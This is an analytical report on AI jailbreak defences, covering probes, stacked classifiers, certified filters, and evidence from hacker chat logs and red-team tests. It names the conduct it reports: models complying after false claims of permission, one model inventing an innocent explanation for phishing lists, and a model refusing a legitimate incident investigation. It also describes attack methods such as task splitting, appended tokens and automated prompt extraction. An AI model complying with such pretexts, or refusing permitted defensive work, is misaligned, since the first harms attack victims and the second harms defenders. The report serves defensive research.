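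Two changes to the training made the probe much more accurate. The first averages the score over 16 consecutive tokens, so a single odd word is unlikely to trigger a block. The second deals with harmful exchanges that begin innocently. The label applies to the whole exchange, so ordinary training would teach the probe to be suspicious of the innocent opening too. Sharma and colleagues instead weight the error at each position t by

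weight = exp(z_t/τ) ÷ sum of exp(z_s/τ) over all positions s

where z_t is the averaged score at that position and they set τ to 1. If the scores at three points in a harmful exchange are −2, 0 and 3, the weights are about 0.01, 0.05 and 0.95. Nearly all of the training signal then concerns the point where the probe already suspects harm. In a harmless exchange with the same scores, the mistaken 3 would get nearly all the weight, so the training strongly discourages confident false alarms.

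Sharma and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attacks they had not used in training. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, nearly as few as with a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions.

A chatbot has to decode a disguised request before answering it, which can also help a probe detect the request. A probe can still be fooled, because the model may understand a request without producing the activations that the probe was trained to detect.

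In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

### How much the redesign gained

In the table, a "serious break" is a jailbreak that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions about weapons, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Compute is shown relative to the earlier design with separate input and output classifiers.

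| System | Compute | Serious breaks | Red-team queries | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the reduction in compute. Sharma and colleagues describe it as 40-fold, but that is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Relative to the earlier design, the reduction is about 29-fold.

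The final system refused 0.05% of messages. Sharma and colleagues contrast this with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but the earlier design refused only 0.073% when they set it up again to compare it with the newer systems, so the improvement is smaller than the 0.38% suggests. The final system refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones. Sharma and colleagues measured its rate over a month of real traffic in a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers record their results without blocking anyone. At that rate, a million messages would mean 500 refusals, some of them presumably justified.

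The final system is probably harder to break than the earlier design, but the apparent fourfold difference in the rate of serious breaks is uncertain because so few were found. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 serious breaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The comparison is also uncertain because the questions, the rewards and the chatbot behind the filters changed between some of the tests.

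No red teamer found a method that got the final system to answer all eight questions with half the detail of the unguarded model. No one found such a method for the two-stage version during its reward programme either, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The successful attack on the final system took 30 hours to find.

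### Why independent errors matter

Adding a second filter helps only if it catches attacks that the first one misses. If two filters each miss 5% of attacks and their errors are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If they miss exactly the same attacks, both miss 5%, and the second filter adds nothing. For cases in between, the rule is

share both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

where p is the share that each filter misses and r is the correlation between their errors.

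| Correlation between errors | Missed by both filters | Chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 22% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 93% |
| 1 | 5% | over 99% |

Even a modest correlation removes much of the benefit. The table is also based on an attacker who tries messages at random, but a real attacker looks for the overlap and keeps using it. Hu and Tan's generator almost completely evaded a vote of five malware detectors, and Nasr and colleagues found that stacking several filters did not stop their adaptive attacks.

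Sharma and colleagues found that, on red-team exchanges, the probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also reduced successful attacks much more than combining two classifiers did. This is a little surprising, because the probe learned from another classifier's labels. Using different information seems to have mattered more than having a different source of labels.

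The researchers chose the best mixture of scores using the same exchanges they used to measure success, so the measured gain may be slightly too high. An equal mixture did almost as well, which suggests the effect is real.

False positives also accumulate. If two filters each flag 1% of harmless messages and the system blocks whatever either one flags, it blocks between 1% and 2% of harmless messages. A fair comparison has to hold the total rate constant. This one set every combination to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of conversations, so the probe's advantage didn't come from blocking more harmless messages.

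### Matching a known secret

Some output checks can work without judging whether a response is harmful. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secret codes in a chatbot's hidden instructions and had another language model try to extract them. The chatbot was Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters turned off. The attacking model learned from each round of ten attempts and could continue for up to 500 rounds.

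Five defences, each tested separately, eventually leaked nearly everything they were meant to protect. An input filter, which combined a list of suspicious patterns with a language-model classifier, failed first, after 39 rounds or about 390 attempts. A defence that placed security rules before and after the other instructions lasted longest, at 277 rounds. It leaked at most a short phrase in its first 25 rounds, so a brief test would have made it look strong.

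Only setups that included an output check in ordinary application code had no leaks. The check compared each answer with the chatbot's hidden instructions and blocked the answer if the two shared text. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks over six runs, although six runs of 5,000 attacks would total 30,000.

The perfect score partly reflects how Deep and colleagues counted leaks. Both the output check and the scoring program looked for exact text, so a secret that the chatbot had reworded, encoded or spelled out letter by letter could have passed the check without counting as a leak. They acknowledge this gap, and they didn't test conversations of more than one message. Their claim that only the output check held also depends on counting minor leaks. With all the other defences combined but no output check, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none leaked a secret, since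 the highest score was 0.10 and a single secret would have scored at least 0.30.

Most of the authors work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's product. The basic argument for the check is still sound, because a text comparison detects any match, whatever instructions the prompt contains.

Harmful advice is much harder for a filter to match than a secret code, which is a fixed string that the operator knows in advance and which does harm only if it is revealed. Nobody can list every sentence that would help someone make a weapon. The same advice can appear in any language or wording, and a sentence about heating a liquid may be harmless in one answer and dangerous in another. Deep and colleagues' result is therefore useful for protecting passwords, though they point out that it is better to keep passwords out of the chatbot's instructions. The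 result is not evidence that an output filter can reliably recognise dangerous advice.

The problem becomes open-ended again when a filter has to find instructions planted in a document. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained a model to delete such instructions and leave the rest of the document intact. The model also receives the user's task, so it can keep a harmless to-do list that contains commands. Attack success fell from over 40% to about 2%, and the assistant's usefulness fell by about 1%. The researchers did not test attacks optimised against the filter, and they expect the most sophisticated ones to get through.

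### Guarantees against small changes

In 2023, researchers proposed perplexity filters, which block text that a language model finds very improbable. These work against the nonsense strings that gradient searches usually produce, but not against jailbreaks in ordinary prose. Ren and colleagues had already shown how a generator could avoid such a check. Adding discriminators lowered their average measure of improbability on Rotten Tomatoes from 7.32 to 2.79, only slightly above the level of real reviews. Language models now write fluent attacks without a discriminator, so a perplexity filter is at best a first check that takes little compute.

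A certified defence comes with a proof that no change up to a stated size can alter the filter's verdict. Erase-and-check, a design for text from 2023, is one example. To protect against up to 20 tokens added at the end of a message, it checks the full message and the 20 shorter versions made by removing tokens one at a time from the end, and blocks the message if any version looks harmful. If an attacker has added 20 tokens or fewer to a harmful request, one of these versions is the original request, so the attack can succeed only if the filter would have missed that request without the added tokens.

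This would help against attacks like those of Bassani and Sanchez, who got every request past Llama Guard 3 8B by adding four tokens. The guard missed only 1% of the plain requests, so if the tokens came at the end, it would miss at most 1% of the altered ones with five checks per message.

False positives are likely to rise, because a harmless message has to pass every check. For example, removing the last five words of "How do I kill a process on my computer?" leaves "How do I kill". With a false positive rate of 1% and 21 independent checks, the filter would block 19% of harmless messages. The real figure would be lower, because the checks would run on similar texts and their errors would overlap. The number of checks also grows quickly if the added tokens can be anywhere in the message. Removing every possible set of up to three tokens from a 100-token message produces about 167,000 versions.

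In randomised smoothing, the filter checks many copies of a message, each with a random selection of words hidden, and follows the majority result. Suppose each copy shows only 10% of the words and an attacker has replaced three of them. About 73% of the copies (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) contain none of the replacements, so the attacker can influence at most 27% of the votes. If the filter would have flagged at least 78% of the copies of the original message, the majority still flags the altered one. However, the filter has to recognise harm from a tenth of the words. Showing half the words would give it more to work with, but only 12.5% of the copies would be free of the replacements, too few to guarantee the result.

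Guarantees of this kind hold only if the attacker changes a limited number of words or tokens. No published guarantee seems to cover free rewording, which can change every word. Neither DARWIN-Guard nor Anthropic's classifiers have a guarantee of either kind, so the evidence that they work comes from tests.

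## What is seen in deployed systems

Hackers often get past the safeguards on commercial AI models just by falsely claiming to have permission, as seen in chat logs that some of them exposed by mistake. But specialist testers now need hours instead of minutes to defeat the best-protected models, and security workers complain that the same protections interfere with their work.

### Logs from attackers' machines

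Programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini keep a record of the user's prompts on the computer where they run. In August 2026, Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, published an analysis of such records from hackers. The researchers found the records online, where the hackers' own security mistakes had exposed them, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*.

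Cisco Talos found that users most often got the model to comply by claiming to have permission. It found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks. Some users split a job into parts that looked harmless separately, a method Glukhov and colleagues had described in theory as mosaic prompts. One hacking toolkit divided its work among more than a dozen specialised AI agents, none of which had the whole plan, and the researchers found little or no sign that any model objected.

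Models sometimes refused, but not consistently. In the logs of one Portuguese-speaking user, the model declined to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation and to make a fake form for stealing passwords. In other conversations, the model attacked a site's passwords after the same user simply claimed to own the site.

Another model objected to a mass emailing, which it called "phishing-adjacent", then dropped the objection when the operator falsely claimed that the recipients were old customers. It also made up an innocent explanation for the suspicious names of the mailing lists. An input filter that reads the conversation receives the same false claim and has no better way to check it, even though it doesn't exchange messages with the operator.

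One user, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, wanted a tool for flooding websites with traffic. The model objected repeatedly, but only after it had delivered the tool's basic functions. Another user argued at length with a model that kept refusing, then switched to an uncensored one.

### How much weight the logs can bear

Cisco Talos describes about a dozen operations but doesn't give a refusal rate, and any rate calculated from the logs would be biased. Suppose 100 hackers ask a chatbot for help, it refuses 90 of them, and those 90 give up. Logs of completed projects would come only from the other ten, so the safeguard would appear never to work. People who leave their logs exposed may also be generally less careful than those who don't, although Cisco Talos rates some of them as highly skilled.

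Not every case is evidence about safeguards. The researchers recovered configuration files and tools used by a French-speaking operator who collected passwords and keys from 54 systems, but they recovered no conversations, so nobody can tell whether the model ever objected. They had conversations from a cryptocurrency-mining operation, but these don't show that AI helped build the mining tools.

The logs are better evidence about model refusals than about filters. The analysis calls both "guardrails", but the objections it quotes are written replies that discuss the request, so they probably come from the model. In most cases the analysis doesn't name the model, so readers can't check whether it had an input filter, or one that covered hacking.

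Cisco also sells security products. Nick Biasini, a senior technical leader at Cisco Talos, told Axios that companies shouldn't trust the guardrails of AI models and should build their own, advice that could benefit Cisco. He acknowledged that the models are "in a tough spot" because they have to support people who look for vulnerabilities for a living.

### Why nobody needed a trained generator

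None of the operations in the logs used anything like AdvGAN. This is very weak evidence that filters would resist such an attack, because hardly anyone would bother to train a generator when a false claim works.

Finding no trained generators in a small sample of hackers is only weak evidence that the method doesn't work. Suppose that one hacker in 100 would use a trained generator if the method worked, and none would if it didn't. The chance of finding no generator among 12 hackers would then be about 89% if the method worked, compared with 100% if it didn't.

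Operators might also miss such an attack in their logs. An attacker would train the generator separately, so the logs would contain only the finished messages, which would look like ordinary prompts if they were fluent.

Attackers can easily get round other obstacles too. Account bans deter people less when they are using someone else's account, and Axios reports that some of these hackers appeared to be using compromised company accounts. We can infer less from the absence of trained generators because simple methods still work on all but a few models.

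### Hours instead of minutes

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests safeguards by looking for universal jailbreaks before or after a model's release. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the institute reported finding one for every system it had tested. The answers these jailbreaks produced were almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, so the attacks avoided most of the accuracy loss that Nikolić and colleagues had found with other jailbreaks.

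The effort involved has changed. Davies gives further timings in *State of Jailbreaks*, an undated talk about the institute's work. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports on a test from April 2026.

| System | Type of request | Expert time needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading system | Biological misuse | 10 minutes | UK AI Security Institute |
| Another, released six months later | Biological misuse | over 7 hours | UK AI Security Institute |
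| One system, best-defended area | Biological misuse | about 5 hours | Davies |
| The same system, other areas | Other harmful requests | about 10 minutes | Davies |
| GPT-5.5 | Hacking | 6 hours | The Decoder |

The rise from ten minutes to seven hours is about fortyfold, but it compares only two systems, both from 2024–2025. Testers defeated the first with an attack that was already public but needed a new one for the second. Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough metric", since it depends on who is attacking and what they already know. A novice would probably need far longer.

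The two timings for a single system are more revealing because the model was equally capable in both tests. The protected area took about 30 times as long to break, so the difference must come from safeguards aimed at that area. The UK AI Security Institute also found that general capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. Greater capability can even make a system easier to attack, if the chatbot can read codes that a weaker monitor can't. Such codes defeated the guards that Bassani and Sanchez tested. The institute attributes the progress to extra safety training, faster repairs and monitoring systems such as Constitutional Classifiers, but doesn't separate their effects. Filters probably contributed, though these figures can't establish how much.

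The GPT-5.5 result suggests that strong protection has spread beyond biology, but six hours is still not long. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify the final version. Penligent, a security company's blog, relays OpenAI's account of similar tests on GPT-5.6, in which the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round before launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

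GPT-5.6 did much better against known techniques. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, tested 1,500 combinations of publicly documented methods on each of four models (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one field. It found no universal attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, but found 448 on Grok 4.5 and 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one cost roughly $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

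FAR.AI concludes that an attack on either of these two models would cost more than $14,200 to find, which is a little too confident. If the true average cost were $14,200 and the attempts were independent, a search of this size would still find nothing 37% of the time. A lower limit with 95% confidence would be about $4,700, still 17 times the cost for Gemini. The limit applies only to this kind of search. The institute's experts, who could invent new attacks, had beaten GPT-5.6 within hours, although OpenAI made repairs before the launch.

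Expert hours may also become a less useful measure, because the UK AI Security Institute announced in February 2026 that it had automated the search for universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### When safeguards stop defenders

In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* recounts that when Hugging Face asked its main cloud-hosted model to help investigate, the model refused. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, and the change delayed its response.

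The article doesn't specify how long the delay was, or whether a filter or the model refused the request. It advises security teams to measure their refusal rates but doesn't give one. In a separate test of 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings, Cisco Talos found that higher reasoning settings sometimes produced blocked responses, but it didn't report how often. There is good evidence that false alarms happen in security work, but very little about how frequent they are.

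In Talos's own logs, at least two of the hackers spent a long time arguing with models that kept refusing, which contradicts the article's further claim that attackers face no such penalty.

Anthropic distinguishes filters from refusals more clearly in its July 2026 description of the classifiers around Claude Fable 5. The classifiers sort security requests into four categories.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
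|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Making ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to break into its systems | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Log analysis and incident response | Allow, apart from some mistaken blocks |

Anthropic calls the deliberate overblocking a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Enlarging the margin involves the same trade-off as lowering a filter's threshold. Investigating a break-in, as Hugging Face wanted to do, would normally count as benign, so blocking it would be a mistake even by Anthropic's rules.

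A classifier that blocks a penetration tester, by contrast, is doing what Anthropic intended. A hired tester and a criminal may send the same message. If 99 testers and one criminal send it, a filter that reads only the message has to block all 100 or none. If it blocks them all, the testers see 99 false alarms, but Anthropic considers the blocks correct. Asking users to state that they have permission doesn't help much, since the hackers in Talos's logs did that too. Anthropic expects to keep blocking this work until it can limit access to people it knows are legitimate.

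Hacking is a harder subject for filters than weapons because many people test computer security for a living and have innocent reasons to ask about it. Anthropic's latest weapons filter refused very little traffic, but that result may not carry over to hacking, since few people have an innocent reason to ask for detailed help with nerve agents.

### Rating how bad a jailbreak is

Fable 5's larger safety margin followed a dispute over the severity of a jailbreak. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Amazon found a way around the model's safeguards, the US government restricted exports, and the model was unavailable for three weeks. Anthropic considered the bypass minor, and Techzine agreed, because less capable models could find the same software flaws. By contrast, researchers who report jailbreaks complain that developers dispute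 the severity of their reports and decide for themselves when to fix the problem, according to Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released a common scale for jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities. The forum's *The AI Security Landscape* describes the group as an industry-supported nonprofit with six members, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each jailbreak gets four scores from 0 to 3, which Tom's Hardware explains in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

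| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | A novice can run it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs a great deal of money, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

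The first two factors measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. Together they produce a rating from low to critical, but the capability gain score limits how far the others can move it. A jailbreak can therefore succeed every time and still get a low rating. The case of the user with the hijacked televisions might score zero for capability gain, because criminals can already buy that kind of attack. An attack that scores zero can still do harm, but ordinary security practices should deal with it.

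The point of comparison changes as other tools improve. In its July 2026 draft scale, Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been severe. The same jailbreak would not be severe at all now, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. One drawback is that the rating for a jailbreak of one company's model can fall because a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, even though the first company's filter hasn't improved.

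Discovery and deployment need separate scores because an attack can be hard to develop but easy to use afterwards. For example, an AdvGAN-style generator that worked on a chatbot filter might score 0 for discovery and 3 for deployment. If someone then published the trained generator, its discovery score could rise to 3 without any change to the attack.

The scale is still provisional. Business Standard reports that the forum is accepting comments on version 1.0 until December 21, 2026, and Tom's Hardware reports that the forum advises against relying on the scale before then. The group that wrote the scale includes companies whose products it would rate, and the scale covers only hacking. It rates jailbreaks that someone has already found, so it can't be used to estimate how often a filter fails.

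### Evidence from use and evidence from tests

Records of real use show what happens after a harmful request gets through, including the actual damage, which guard-model tests and other benchmarks don't measure. In Talos's logs, the Portuguese-speaking user tried about 1.9 million passwords without a successful login. In another case, a model adapted an exploit and ran it repeatedly against a live service but never gained control. A test that recorded only whether the model complied would count both requests as successes. The French-speaking operator started with 9,180 possible targets and collected data from 54.

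Only an experiment can show what a filter contributed. Sharma and colleagues could run the same prompts with and without each classifier, but nobody can rerun a hacker's project with the filter removed. In experiments, researchers can also try attacks that criminals have had no reason to use, including those produced by trained generators, and find a weakness before anyone exploits it.

AI companies' servers can record every message, the filter's score and which layer, if any, stopped it, including attempts by people who gave up. If a company had a reviewer judge a random sample of blocked messages and published how many were harmless, outsiders could estimate what share of its filter's blocks are mistakes. They would need a second sample, of messages the filter let through, to estimate how much harm it misses.
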